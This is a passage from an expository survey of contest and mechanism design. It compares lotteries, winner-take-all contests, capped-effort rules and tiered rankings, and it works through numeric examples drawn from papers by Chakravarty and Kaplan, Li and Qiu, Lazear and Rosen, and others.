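When the virtual value for utility falls at first and then rises, the strongest types should compete and the rest should draw lots. For example, suppose two contestants want a prize that a contestant at percentile q (as a fraction) values at 1/(2√(1 − q)) + q − ½. A lottery and a contest each give them a joint payoff of 1. If the higher effort wins but efforts below 0.95 do not count, and lots decide when nobody reaches that minimum, the joint payoff rises to 1.07 and only the top 9% of types try. Drawing lots when nobody reaches the minimum would reduce effort, which hurts a designer who wants to maximize it, but here the draw helps because it awards the prize without requiring effort. Chakravarty and Kaplan compare this rule to the New York marathon, where runners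 can secure a place through a fast time or a number of approved races, and a lottery fills the remaining places.

### Whose payoff counts

The sum of the contestants' payoffs depends on the unit that measures them, and the choice of unit can decide which rule is best. Chakravarty and Kaplan show this with two populations. In the first, a contestant at percentile q values the prize at q, and each unit of work costs him (1 − q)². In the second, both numbers are multiplied by 1 − q. A contestant at a given percentile behaves the same way in both populations. With two contestants, the sum of payoffs in the first population is 0.56 under a contest and 0.50 under a lottery, so the contest is best. In the second, the lottery is best, at 0.17 against 0.13, because the payoffs of able contestants count for less.

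If the density of types never falls as ability rises, a lottery is best however the designer weights the contestants' payoffs, even if she counts only those of the most able. A uniform distribution meets this condition, which is consistent with the earlier finding that no type does better in the contest than in the lottery.

### The cost of not having money

If the designer could charge money and return it to the contestants as a group, or spend it on something equally useful to them, she could always give k prizes to the k people who value them most, with no loss. Hartline and Roughgarden measure how far she falls short of this outcome without that option.

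A designer who cannot screen applicants at all may lose a factor of n/k, where n is the number of applicants and k is the number of prizes. For example, if there is one prize and only one of 1,024 applicants has any use for it, a lottery gives it to that applicant with probability 1/1,024.

If she can make people burn effort, the loss factor is at most of order 1 + log(n/k). Hartline and Roughgarden prove this with a scheme that needs no knowledge of the distribution:

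1. Choose a number m at random from k, 2k, 4k and so on up to n.
2. Draw the k winners by lot from the m people with the highest values.
3. Make each winner bear a cost equal to the value of the next person below those m.

For each m above k, the joint payoff is at least k/2 times the difference in value between the people ranked m/2 + 1 and m + 1. For m = k, it is at least half the total amount by which the k winners' values exceed the next person's. Over all possible m, these lower bounds add up to half of the full value. The designer picks each m with equal probability, so on average she gets at least 1/(2(1 + log₂(n/k))) of the full value. With 1,024 applicants and one prize, that is 1/22.

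The loss can grow like this when types are exponentially distributed with mean 1. The virtual value for utility is then 1 for everyone, so no rule leaves the contestants with more than 1 per prize, while the prizes are worth about 1 + ln(n/k) each to the contestants who value them most. If 1,000 researchers apply for 100 grants, the ideal allocation is worth about 3.3 per grant and the best rule without money gives 1.

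With two contestants, a designer who knows nothing about the distribution of their values can still get two thirds of the ideal. She holds a contest with probability ⅓ and a coin toss with probability ⅔, and announces which it will be before anyone starts work. The pair's combined payoff is, on average, the difference between their values in the contest and half the sum of their values in the coin toss. Weighted by ⅓ and ⅔, these add up to two thirds of the higher value, whatever the distribution. For uniform types that is 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the lottery she would choose if she knew the distribution. Ezra and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than two thirds.

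### How much of the prize contestants waste

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, ask what share of their expected winnings contestants spend on competing. With n contestants, uniform types and a single prize, every type spends (n − 1)/n, which is half with two contestants and 90% with ten.

The share does not depend on the difficulty of the task or the value of the prize. If an admissions office makes its exam harder, students study until they have spent the same share as before. Frankel and Kartik conclude that debating the length of admission tests may not address the source of the waste.

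Fewer competitors or more prizes reduce the waste. For a competitor of type 0.8 in a field of three, the waste is 67% with one prize and 39% with two. A test that gives able people a larger advantage also helps, because they can separate themselves from the rest with less effort.

If ability has an upper limit and the number of prizes is fixed, contestants eventually spend the full value of the prizes as the field grows. In the third case above, where ability has no upper limit, ten contestants together keep half of the prize's value, and a field of any size keeps at least a third.

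High waste alone does not make a lottery better than a contest, because other people may be able to use the information the contest produces. Frankel and Kartik give the example of firms that invest more in workers they believe to be able. Suppose a worker's value to a firm grows with the square of his ability θ, and his cost of signaling is proportional to 1/θ. He then wastes two thirds of his gain, leaving only a third of the possible value. If ability is uniformly distributed, firms would get 75% of that value by treating all workers as average, so the signal is not worth having. It becomes worthwhile when workers differ far more in ability.

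### Adding randomness to pick better people

A university may want to admit able students and spare applicants the strain of competing. *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (Yan, 2024) studies a designer who values the ability of those she selects and dislikes the effort cost. Each applicant either works hard or does not, and the designer must fill every place.

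Suppose two applicants compete for one place, and hard work costs the ablest type nothing and the weakest type half the value of the place. If the place goes to whoever worked, with a coin toss for ties, working raises an applicant's chance by ½ whatever the rival does. Everyone therefore works, and the designer learns nothing about their ability. A lottery would give the same selection without the effort, which costs each applicant an average of 0.25 times the value of the place.

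Yan's remedy is for the designer to overlook hard work some of the time. If the designer overlooks it with probability ⅓, working raises the chance of success by only ⅓, and the weakest third of applicants stop trying. On Yan's scale, random selection scores 0 and always selecting someone of the highest ability scores 1.

| Hard work overlooked | Share who work hard | Selection score | Average cost |
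|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 of the time | 67% | 0.148 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 of the time | 50% | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| Always | 0% | 0 | 0 |

So some randomness both improves selection and saves effort. Randomness beyond a third saves more effort but worsens selection, and how far the designer should go depends on how much she minds the effort. Yan proves that a designer who minds it enough should always add randomness. The gain in selection comes from limiting applicants to two levels of effort. If they could choose any level, the abler one would work harder and the contest would always identify him.

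### Giving effort some weight

Between the designer who wants only effort and the one who regards it as pure waste there is a whole range. Hartline and Roughgarden, in *Optimal Platform Design*, write down the virtual value for any objective that is linear in prize value and payments. Put a weight w on effort and 1 − w on the contestants' payoff, with linear cost. The virtual value is then

w[θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] + (1 − w)(1 − F(θ))/f(θ) = wθ + (1 − 2w)(1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

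Setting w = 1 gives Myerson's virtual value, and w = 0 gives the virtual value for utility. At w = ½ the rent term disappears and the designer cares only about the value of the prize to its recipient, as if effort were a transfer of money.

When types are uniformly distributed, the expression becomes (1 − 2w) + (3w − 1)θ, which rises with ability θ exactly when w is above ⅓. The best rule depends on w as follows.

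| Weight on effort | Best rule, uniform types |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Lottery |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Winner-take-all, no minimum effort |
| Above 1/2 | Winner-take-all, excluding types below (2w − 1)/(3w − 1) |

With two researchers, the contest produces a total effort of ⅓ and a joint payoff of ⅓, so it scores ⅓ for any weight w. The coin toss scores (1 − w)/2, which is less than ⅓ when w exceeds ⅓. This threshold is the same for any number of contestants.

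Whether a lottery is best depends on the distribution of types. With exponential types, the virtual value is wθ + 1 − 2w, which rises with θ whenever the weight w on effort is positive, so even a very small weight makes a contest best. The formula also assumes linear cost, because otherwise a unit of effort no longer corresponds to a unit of cost. This assumption is unnecessary when w is 0, so the case for a lottery holds for every cost function, although the case for several prizes depends on which cost function applies.

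### If the effort builds skill

Defenders of contests reply that the effort may have some value. Students who cram for an exam learn some of the material, and researchers may think more clearly about a project after writing a proposal.

Whether this helps the case for a contest depends on who benefits. Chakravarty and Kaplan consider contestants who recover a fixed share of their effort cost, for instance because they enjoy the work or learn from it. The best rule does not change, and contestants work more until their net cost is the same as before. A student who recovers half the cost of studying studies until that cost has doubled, and he ends up no better off.

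Benefits to other people favor contests. If each unit of effort cost creates a benefit b for people other than the contestants, the designer in effect puts a weight of b/(1 + b) on effort. With uniform types, a contest then beats a lottery when b is above ½, meaning that others gain more than 50 pence for every pound's worth of effort.

Effort may also improve the trait the designer selects for. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2022) studies a designer who allocates places, such as university seats, without money, to applicants who can invest in improving the trait she values. A lottery that ignores the trait has a further drawback in this setting, because it gives nobody a reason to invest. Yan likewise accepts that an ordinary contest is nearly always best if the effort is useful enough to count as a net gain.

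Researchers write some grant proposals only because there is a grant to win, which shows that they do not find the effort worthwhile for themselves. The effort may still be useful to the funder, who may learn enough from the proposals to choose better projects, or to other researchers, who may benefit from better planned research.

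## Faked signals and other cases where the payoff formula fails

Every derivation so far has relied on a given effort costing every type the same, as it does in the payoff θx − c(a). An abler contestant who acts as a weaker one does better than the weaker one only because he places a higher value on the same chance of winning, so the payoff rises with type at the rate Q(θ). This still holds when cost is convex, and rescaling the payoff extends it to a cost of c(a)/θ.

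The argument fails when ability lowers the cost in some other way. For example, a weak applicant has to exaggerate to look as good as a strong one who describes his project honestly. Housing applicants hide income to qualify, and contractors set up shell companies to appear larger. *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling* (Li and Qiu, 2025) studies how to allocate prizes based on such signals when the designer regards the faking as waste.

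In the simplest version, a contestant of type θ sends a signal s. A signal up to θ doesn't reduce his payoff, and each unit beyond θ reduces it by η. Everyone values the prize at 1, so the payoff is x when he is honest and x − η(s − θ) when he inflates his signal.

### How the payoff rises with ability

Suppose a researcher inflates his signal to s. A researcher whose ability is 0.1 higher can send the same signal with 0.1 less exaggeration, which saves 0.1η. The saving is the same whatever the chance that s wins, so the payoff of a type who always inflates rises with ability at the rate η. A type who never inflates bears no cost, so his payoff is Q(θ).

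If the rules make a contestant inflate only some of the time, his payoff rises with his type at a rate of η times the probability that he inflates. That probability depends on the rules as well as on the winning chances, so payoff equivalence fails. Li and Qiu show this in an earlier draft of *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling*, using an example with η = 1 and two contestants whose types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both of the following schemes give the prize to the abler contestant.

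In the first scheme, the highest signal wins. If everyone else is honest, a contestant who inflates his signal by 0.1 raises his chance of winning by 0.1 but incurs a faking cost of 0.1, so he gains nothing. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which nobody wastes anything on faking and type θ has an expected payoff of θ.

In the second scheme, only the winner has to signal. Each contestant reports his type, and the one with the higher report must send a signal equal to 1 plus the other's report. The winner's cost averages 2/3. A contestant inflates his signal only when he wins, so his payoff rises at the rate Q(θ) = θ, as in Myerson's formula, and type θ has an expected payoff of θ²/2. Type 0.8 wins 80% of the time in both schemes, but his expected payoff is 0.80 in the first and 0.32 in the second. The weakest type expects zero in both.

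A weaker form of payoff equivalence still holds. Li and Qiu (2026) prove that if each contestant's signal depends only on his own type, the winning chances and the lowest type's payoff determine everyone's payoff. But a change in the lowest type's payoff no longer shifts every payoff by the same amount. Suppose the foundation tosses a coin between two researchers, and η = 1. Every type expects a payoff of ½. If the foundation requires a signal of ½ to enter the toss, type 0 loses ½, type 0.3 loses 0.2, and type 0.8 loses nothing. In Myerson's setting, all three types would have lost ½.

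### Why coordinating the signals does worse

A designer who collects reports first could tell the likely losers not to compete. This saves their effort, but the remaining contestant also learns that he is about to win, which makes a false report more tempting. To deter weaker types from misreporting, the designer has to demand more from the winner.

Li and Qiu illustrate the trade-off with two contestants who are equally likely to be of type 0 or type ½, and a cost of half the square of the exaggeration. The abler contestant wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. The strong type therefore wins ¾ of the time and the weak type ¼. If only the winner signals, the strong type must send a signal of 1.15 to keep the weak type from copying him, and his expected payoff is 0.589. If he signals whether he wins or loses, a signal of 1 is enough, and his expected payoff is 0.625. The weak type's expected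 payoff is 0.25 in both cases.

Their general proof compares an uncertain demand with a certain one.

1. Take any scheme in which abler types never have a lower chance of winning, and suppose the signal it demands from some type depends on what his rivals report.
2. Replace the uncertain demand with the certain signal that he finds equally costly on average. His payoff and his chance of winning stay the same.
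3. The next type down would have found the uncertain demand as costly as some lower certain signal. The new demand therefore deters him more than the old one did.
4. The designer can now reduce the demand until the next type down is just indifferent, and the reduction benefits the type who has to meet it. She repeats this from the lowest type upwards.

In the example, the uncertain demand is as costly as a fixed signal of 1.07 for the strong type and a fixed signal of 1 for the weak type. The designer can give back the difference.

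Step 3 requires what Li and Qiu call increasing certainty equivalence. For any random signal requirement, the fixed signal with the same expected cost to a contestant must not fall as his ability rises. If the cost depends only on the size of the exaggeration, this condition holds when the logarithm of marginal cost is concave, as it is for linear and quadratic costs. It also holds for a firm that bids more than its cash holdings and pays a linear or quadratic premium to borrow the rest. The proof further assumes that if a less able contestant would accept a higher signal for a better chance of winning, so would a more able one.

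When ability and effort cost enter the payoff separately, the equally costly signal is the same for all types. Coordination then neither helps nor hurts, so the money-burning analysis with linear costs didn't need to include it.

The condition can fail. Suppose the first half-unit of exaggeration costs 1 per unit, anything beyond it costs 5 per unit, and the two types are 0 and 0.1. If everyone signals, the strong type must send 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.35. If only the winner signals, the strong type must send 0.533 when he wins and expects 0.425. The part of the signal above 0.5 costs the weak type 5 per unit but the strong type only 1, so it deters the weak type from copying at little cost to the strong one. Li and Qiu prove that when the equally costly signal strictly falls with ability, some uncertain demand beats the best certain one for at least one population of types.

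Under these conditions, this designer, who wants as little effort as possible, should let each contestant act on his own type alone, just as Zhang's effort-maximizing designer should. Li and Qiu extend the advice to other information. A funder who knows how many applicants or grants there will be should not announce it before applicants choose their signals.

### Winning chances that fall with ability

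A second step of Myerson's argument also fails. The proof that the chance of winning cannot fall with ability adds two incentive conditions so that the effort costs cancel, but they cancel only if both types bear the same cost for the same treatment.

Li and Qiu give an example with a single applicant whose type is uniform between 0 and 1, again with η = 1. He can send a signal of ⅔ for a ½ chance of the prize. Or he can enter a lottery in which, with probability ⅔, the designer gives him the prize for a signal of 1, and otherwise he gets nothing and need not signal. Types between ½ and ¾ prefer the first option because they barely have to exaggerate. Weaker and stronger types prefer the second, so the middle types have the lowest chance of winning.

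The designer has no reason to use such a scheme. Li and Qiu show that she can rearrange the same winning chances so that they rise with ability, and every type does at least as well. This result requires one further condition on preferences, which linear and quadratic costs satisfy.

### Contests with tiers

The designer can do all of this without reports. Li and Qiu show that when contestants are identical, every scheme that treats them alike and lets each signal according to his own type is equivalent to a coarse ranking contest or a random choice among several such contests. In a coarse ranking contest, the designer groups signals into bands, treats signals within a band as tied, awards prizes from the highest band down, and draws lots in the band where the prizes run out. Their result on coordination also covers contestants who differ in advance, but this equivalence does not.

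### The best scheme for two researchers

In their 2026 paper, Li and Qiu look for the best winning chances when the designer puts a weight α on the winner's ability and 1 − α on the contestants' joint payoff. They cannot use a virtual value. In Myerson's formula, every abler type's payoff includes the sum of the winning chances below him, so each type's chance has a fixed price. Here, when the lowest type bears no cost, the payoff of type θ is

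the smallest value of Q(t) + η(θ − t) over all types t up to θ.

A change in one type's chance of winning may therefore affect many abler types or none. Swapping the roles of signal and prize, so that the winning chance acts as the payment, does not help either, because Myerson's payments can take any value but winning chances must fit the number of prizes.

Li and Qiu instead use optimal control, a method for choosing a whole curve at once, and find that the best scheme divides types into ranges of three kinds:

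- Where the chance of winning under strict ranking rises more slowly than η, exaggeration does not pay. The designer ranks these types strictly, and they are honest.
- Where strict ranking would lead to exaggeration, she may flatten the winning chance so that it rises at exactly the rate η. An abler contestant still has a better chance, but not a certain win over a weaker one, and everyone is honest.
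- Or she may keep the strict ranking and accept the exaggeration.

Measures that only reduce exaggeration without ending it are never best.

Their example has two contestants, η = 1 and F(θ) = θ², so strong contestants are common. Under winner-take-all, type θ wins with probability θ². For types below ½, this probability rises with θ at a rate below 1, so they signal honestly. Abler types send a signal of θ² + ¼. Type 0.8 signals 0.89, wins 64% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.55.

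With a weight of 0.9 on ability, their conditions put the boundaries at 0.34 and 0.79. Types below 0.34 are honest under strict ranking, types between the boundaries are honest because the designer flattens their chances of winning, and types above 0.79 exaggerate. Type 0.6 has a slightly better chance than under winner-take-all and no longer exaggerates. Type 0.8 still exaggerates, but he wastes 0.065 instead of 0.09 because the types just below him are better off and so less tempted to copy him. Nobody sends a signal between 0.79 and 0.85, and the designer has to treat any signal in that gap as 0.79.

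If the weight on ability is below about 0.76, the designer flattens the chances of everyone above 0.22, and nobody exaggerates at all.

| Rule | Winner's average ability | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.667 | 1 |
| Flattened above 0.22 | 0.775 | 1 |
| Flattened from 0.34 to 0.79 | 0.798 | 0.896 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.800 | 0.854 |

The second rule imposes no cost on the contestants, yet it chooses better winners than the coin toss because it gives the designer some information about ability. That is impossible when all effort is costly and everyone values the prize equally, because the designer then learns about ability only by making people work.

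### Large fields

As the number of applicants for a single prize grows, the designer can strictly rank a wider range of types without causing exaggeration, and this range eventually covers almost everyone. Li and Qiu prove that the best scheme therefore converges to winner-take-all in form, but that the payoff from winner-take-all does not come close to the best payoff, however large the field.

Both hold because the range where the two rules differ shrinks towards the top of the ability scale, where the winner almost always is. Under winner-take-all, the chance of winning jumps from near zero to one within this narrow range. The payoff can rise only at the rate η, so it barely rises over the range, and the top types waste the difference.

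The table shows this for uniform types and η = 1. It compares winner-take-all with a rule that flattens the top types' chances of winning just enough to keep everyone honest, so the applicants' joint payoff is always 1.

| Applicants | Share of types with flattened chances | Winner's ability, flattened | Winner's ability, winner-take-all | Joint payoff, winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 0.850 | 0.909 | 0.56 |
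| 100 | 14% | 0.953 | 0.990 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

For a designer who weights ability and payoffs equally, the flattened rule is worth 1.9 times as much as winner-take-all with 1,000 applicants. Li and Qiu give a general lower bound on this ratio, which is about 1.2 for equal weights and a top ability of 1. Analyses that treat a large field as a continuum, as Olszewski and Siegel's do, would not show this gap.

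When there are many prizes, the designer should also soften the ranking, but around the marginal applicant. Suppose a university has places for half its applicants, whose types are uniform, and η = 4. If it admits strictly by score, the cut-off rises to 0.75. Applicants of ability between 0.5 and 0.75 all inflate their scores to reach it, which wastes a quarter of the value of the places. If the chance of admission instead rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.375 to 1 at 0.625, nobody inflates. The average ability of those admitted falls only from 0.750 to 0.745, and no applicant is worse off.

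The gains go to applicants around the cut-off and just above it. Li and Qiu compare this to Director's law, the claim that public programs mainly benefit the middle classes. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who found that in Turkish university admissions, allocating some places at random, especially among students with low scores, reduces stress overall.

### Types with two parts

The payoff formula also applies only when a single number describes each contestant. In a photography contest, most entrants took their pictures before they heard of the contest and decide only whether to enter. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, describe such a contestant by two numbers, the quality of his entry and the cost of submitting it.

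When contestants choose only whether to enter, a ratio of quality and cost cannot replace the two separate values, as it could when contestants chose their effort, because quality alone decides the chance of winning and cost decides whether that chance is worth taking. Two people with the same chance can have different payoffs if their costs differ. In a photography contest, the best photographer may stay at home while a weaker one enters. The usual method finds the equilibrium for every set of prizes and then picks the best set, but here there is no simple ordering of types to work with.

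If everyone has the same cost, the problem becomes simple again. Contestants enter if their quality is above some threshold, and any designer who likes more and better entries wants that threshold as low as possible. Entrants always submit their best work, so a prize much larger than the cost does not improve their entries. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that the designer should give equal prizes to a certain number of top entries. With a very large pool of contestants and prize money of ten times the cost of entering, eight equal prizes attract 5.6 entrants on average, while a single prize attracts 2.3. A single prize is never best once the money exceeds 2.72 times the cost.

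For arbitrary combinations of quality and cost, they show that winner-take-all gives an expected best entry at least one third as good as the best possible contest does. The proof avoids solving for the equilibrium:

1. Consider any group of entrants who all at least break even, even if some people outside the group would also like to enter. The best entry in the true equilibrium is at least as good as the best entry from such a group. This is not obvious, since extra entrants could scare off better ones. But if the equilibrium had fewer strong entrants, the members of the group would face weaker competition there and would enter too.
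2. Split the entrants in the best possible contest into those whose cost is at most half the prize money and those whose cost is higher. Its best entry is no better than the best from each half added together.
3. Construct a group that breaks even under winner-take-all for each half. The comparison shows that winner-take-all does at least as well as the high-cost half and at least half as well as the low-cost half, which gives a total of three.

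The designer can get this guarantee without knowing the distribution. The guarantee also holds if the quality scale is relabeled in a way that preserves the order, because the contest uses only ranks. But it is a much weaker result than Myerson's, since it only limits the loss and doesn't give the best rule.

### Unlike contestants with convex cost

When contestants come from different populations and cost is convex, the payoff formula still holds for each of them, but it can no longer be turned into a rule for awarding the prize in the next step.

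Suppose again that the junior researcher's type is uniform between 0 and 1 and the senior's is uniform between 0 and 2. With linear cost, the designer only has to compare their virtual values once. With a cost of a² for effort a, the effort she gains by giving a researcher a larger share of the prize also depends on how hard he already works. If she starts by giving the grant to whoever ranks higher within his own population, a slightly larger share raises the strongest senior's effort at a rate of 1 per unit of prize and the strongest junior's at a rate of 0.71, so she should favor the senior. As she does so, the senior works harder and his rate falls, while the junior works less and his rate rises. She therefore has to solve for the allocation rule and the efforts together.

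Zhang solved this circular problem for identical contestants by testing one benchmark, winner-take-all, which gives more able types as much as any rule can. No such benchmark exists when juniors compete against seniors. Each way of matching junior types to senior types produces a different rule that always awards the whole prize to one contestant, and none of these rules gives the strongest members of both populations the most they could get.

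There are also more limits on winning chances, because a junior and a senior face one for each pair of ability levels, while two identical researchers face only one for each level. For example, juniors with ability above 0.8 and seniors with ability above 1.3 can together expect at most 0.48 of the grant, which is the probability that the contest includes at least one such researcher. The designer also can't simplify the problem by averaging the two schedules, because swapping the schedules of a junior and a senior changes total effort.

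## The case for starting from unobserved effort

So far, contestants' ability has been private, and the designer has seen their effort, or the signal they sent, exactly. But colleagues competing for a promotion are often about equally able and know it, while their manager sees only results that mix effort with luck, or relies on a supervisor who dislikes giving bad ratings. A second branch of contest theory starts from these conditions.

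If all contestants are identical, with θ equal to 1 and payoff x − c(a), Myerson's method does not help. Nobody can pass for a less able contestant, so nobody earns an information rent, and there is no virtual value to calculate. The designer's remaining problem is to get people to work hard when she cannot pay them directly for their effort.

### Promotions as prizes

Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, started this branch with a model of two workers. Each worker's output is the skill he has invested in plus luck. The firm pays W₁ to the worker with the higher output and W₂ to the other, whatever the margin. Extra skill raises a worker's chance of winning at the rate g(0), where g is the density of the difference between the two workers' luck. He therefore invests until

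(W₁ − W₂) · g(0) = C′(skill),

where C is the cost of acquiring skill. Only the gap between the prizes affects how much he invests. Firms compete for workers, and this pushes the gap to the level at which the marginal cost of skill equals the value of the output it produces. Workers then acquire as much skill as they would if the firm paid them by the unit.

If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap has to be about 3.5σ times the value of a unit of output. For a unit worth $100 and a standard deviation of two units, that is $709. Riskier work needs a larger gap because extra skill then raises the chance of winning by less.

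Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills have not tripled. The president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone below him. A firm would choose this arrangement when ranking its managers costs less than measuring what each one produces.

The model does not determine how to divide a fixed prize. With more than two risk-neutral workers, it determines the size of only the first and last prizes. The model also depends on workers being alike. If they differ and only they know it, Lazear and Rosen show that weak workers will try to join contests among strong ones, and firms have to screen applicants by other means.

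### Steeper prizes among equals

Lazear and Rosen's equilibrium exists only if luck matters enough. When the highest effort always wins, identical contestants randomize their effort, as the finalists do in Moldovanu and Sela's two-stage contest.

Suppose three identical researchers compete for one grant worth 1, and an effort of *a* costs a². In equilibrium, each picks an effort uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An effort of *a* then beats both rivals with probability a², which equals its cost, so every effort in that range has an expected payoff of zero. Expected effort is ½ per researcher and 1.5 in total.

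Now split the grant into two halves, so that everyone but the last researcher gets one. If q is the probability that a given effort beats any one rival, it escapes last place with probability 1 − (1 − q)². The cost must again equal the expected prize:

a² = ½(1 − (1 − q)²).

Efforts now range from 0 to 0.71 and average 0.56, for a total of 1.67.

Each researcher bears an expected cost of ⅓ in both contests, because competition makes the total expected cost equal the grant however the designer divides it. Two prizes spread that cost more evenly than one, so they draw more effort when cost is convex. With linear cost, total effort would be 1 in both contests.

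Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, prove that making prizes more unequal always lowers effort among any number of identical contestants with convex costs, so the best division gives equal prizes to everyone but the last. Strack (2017) adds, in the abstract of an earlier version, that steeper prizes make effort worse in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance, so they hurt any designer with diminishing returns to each contestant's effort.

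Fang and colleagues find the same for two other ways of intensifying competition, adding contestants and scaling up the contest. Adding a fourth researcher to the winner-take-all contest lowers average effort from 0.50 to 0.40, although total effort still rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Average effort is 0.67 when two separate pairs each compete for one grant, but falls to 0.64 when all four researchers compete for the same two grants. They conclude that softer grading curves and less steep promotion systems can raise output as well as reduce inequality.

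With the same quadratic cost and three contestants whose abilities are private and uniformly distributed, Zhang finds that a single prize is optimal. The result differs from the one for identical contestants because of the information rent. When ability is private, splitting the prize spreads the cost of effort more evenly, but it also lets able contestants keep more of the prize, so the total cost of effort falls. Identical contestants keep nothing under either division, so splitting the prize spreads the cost more evenly without reducing the total.

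### Capping the competition

Even with two prizes, the researchers randomize, which wastes some of their cost. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Optimal contest design*, let the designer choose both the prizes and the rule that links effort to prizes, and find that she should remove the randomness altogether.

She can do this by capping the effort that counts. Suppose the foundation offers two prizes of ½, counts any effort above 0.577 as 0.577, and breaks ties by lot. If all three researchers exert 0.577, each wins a prize with probability ⅔, so each expects to win ⅓, which equals the cost of the effort. A researcher who does less comes last and wins nothing, and doing more doesn't improve the chance of a prize.

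| Rule | Individual effort | Total effort | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize | 0 to 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Two equal prizes | 0 to 0.71 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Two equal prizes, effort capped at 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.73 | 0.58 |

The ranking reverses for a designer who uses only the best entry. She benefits from the randomness, because the highest of three scattered efforts is higher than their average.

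With a cap, risk-neutral researchers would also exert 0.577 for a single prize, since a one-third chance of the whole grant is worth the same as a two-thirds chance of half. Equal prizes matter once contestants dislike risk. Write u for the value a contestant places on money. The highest effort that a cap can sustain satisfies

c(a) = average of u over all prizes − u(last prize),

because a contestant who slacks gets the last prize for certain. The designer should therefore set the last prize to zero, which makes the punishment as large as possible. She should make all the others equal, because risk-averse contestants value an even division more. That gives n − 1 equal prizes and one of zero.

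If u(t) = √t, for example, one prize produces total effort of 1.73 and two equal prizes produce 2.06. Moving a tenth of the money to last place, so that the prizes are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, cuts the total to 1.46.

Letina and colleagues show that a Tullock contest, a lottery in which more effort buys better odds, works as well as a cap if its odds respond to effort strongly enough but not too strongly. With three contestants, each one's weight in the draw should be his effort cost raised to the power 2.4. If the power were lower, contestants could slack and keep good odds. If it were higher, they would be tempted to outdo each other until they randomized again. The right power rises with the number of contestants, to about 4.7 with ten, so with many contestants the optimal lottery is close to an ordinary contest.

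Some measurement error does no harm, because the best rule needs only moderate precision. Suppose the foundation observes each effort with an error uniformly distributed within ±w. In the example, it can still get an effort of 0.577 from everyone if w is at most 0.144. It sets the cap at 0.577 − w, so that anyone who exerts an effort of 0.577 is sure to reach it.

Larger errors in the signal reduce the effort a designer can induce. Letina and colleagues consider a signal that is sometimes right and sometimes pure noise. If it is right half the time, a researcher who does nothing still has his usual chance of a prize the other half. The foundation can then ask only for an effort of about 0.41, which costs 1/6, and each researcher keeps the other 1/6 as rent. The best contest still has n − 1 equal prizes, though a designer who can choose the budget should make them smaller.

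This result is sensitive to some of its assumptions. If entering is costly, the last prize may have to be positive to attract contestants. If contestants like risk, a single prize becomes best, but the rule should still be moderately precise.

A designer who sees effort perfectly could also pay each contestant a fixed sum for it instead of running a contest. In the example with u(t) = √t and a cost of a², this would earn her 0.472 per contestant, measured as effort minus money paid. The best contest earns 0.375 per contestant with two contestants and 0.456 with ten. Letina and colleagues prove that the gap between the best contest and fixed payments approaches zero as the number of contestants grows.

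They use a contest anyway because the designer may be unable to trust her own judge. Their earlier 2020 paper studies a firm that leaves the assessment to a reviewer who cares about the workers. Left to himself, he would go easy on anyone who slacked. If the firm fixes the prizes beforehand, he has to give someone the zero prize, so workers can believe he will give it to whoever did least.

### When luck decides the ranking

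Letina and colleagues let the designer use the size of each measured result, but many contests use only the ranking. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, study such contests among identical, risk-neutral contestants whose output is effort plus luck. They assume that luck varies enough for everyone to choose the same effort without randomizing.

All contestants then work equally hard, and luck alone determines who comes first. A contestant still has a reason to work, because a little more effort might move him ahead of someone slightly luckier. The strength of this incentive depends on how closely contestants are bunched around the rank at which the prize money changes.

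Drugov and Ryvkin first show that the designer should give equal prizes to some number of top contestants, r, and nothing to the rest. Effort then satisfies

c′(a) = (1/n) × the expected hazard rate of luck at the luckiest loser.

The hazard rate here describes luck instead of ability. With r prizes, the luckiest loser is the contestant with the (r + 1)th-best draw, so adding a prize means the luckiest loser has a worse draw. If the hazard rate rises with luck, a single prize is best, because the luckiest loser's hazard rate is then highest. If it falls with luck, the designer should reward everyone but the last contestant. If it is constant, every division that gives the last contestant nothing does equally well.

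For three contestants with a cost of a², the total efforts are:

| Distribution of luck | Hazard rate | One prize | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a range of 2 | Rises | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F(x) = 1 − 1/x, from 1 up | Falls | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The last distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme good luck is fairly common. The luckiest contestant is then usually so far ahead that a bit more effort by anyone else would not catch him, while the contestants lower down are close together. Drugov and Ryvkin suggest that this describes sales of creative products and parts of finance, where firms often concentrate rewards at the top.

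Many distributions have a hazard rate that first rises and then falls. For these, the best number of prizes grows with the number of contestants. In one example, F(x) = x²/(1 + x²), the designer should reward the top four or five of ten contestants. If good and bad luck of the same size are equally likely, she should always reward fewer than half the contestants.

The shape of the cost function doesn't affect the choice of prizes here, because nobody randomizes and the function only converts a given incentive into effort. In the contest without luck, it determined the best prizes because it determined how much was lost to randomness in effort. So a manager who observes a ranking needs to know what kind of luck her staff face before she divides the bonus pool. That luck must also be outside their control. Kim and colleagues found that a single prize tends to do best when contestants choose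 their own luck.

### Drawing lots above a threshold

A research funder with thousands of applicants can set a threshold and then either fund everyone above it or hold a lottery among them. The earlier example showed that the lottery does better when the funder sees effort exactly and all applicants are equally able. Valvassori Bolgè asks whether this still holds when the funder sees effort with error.

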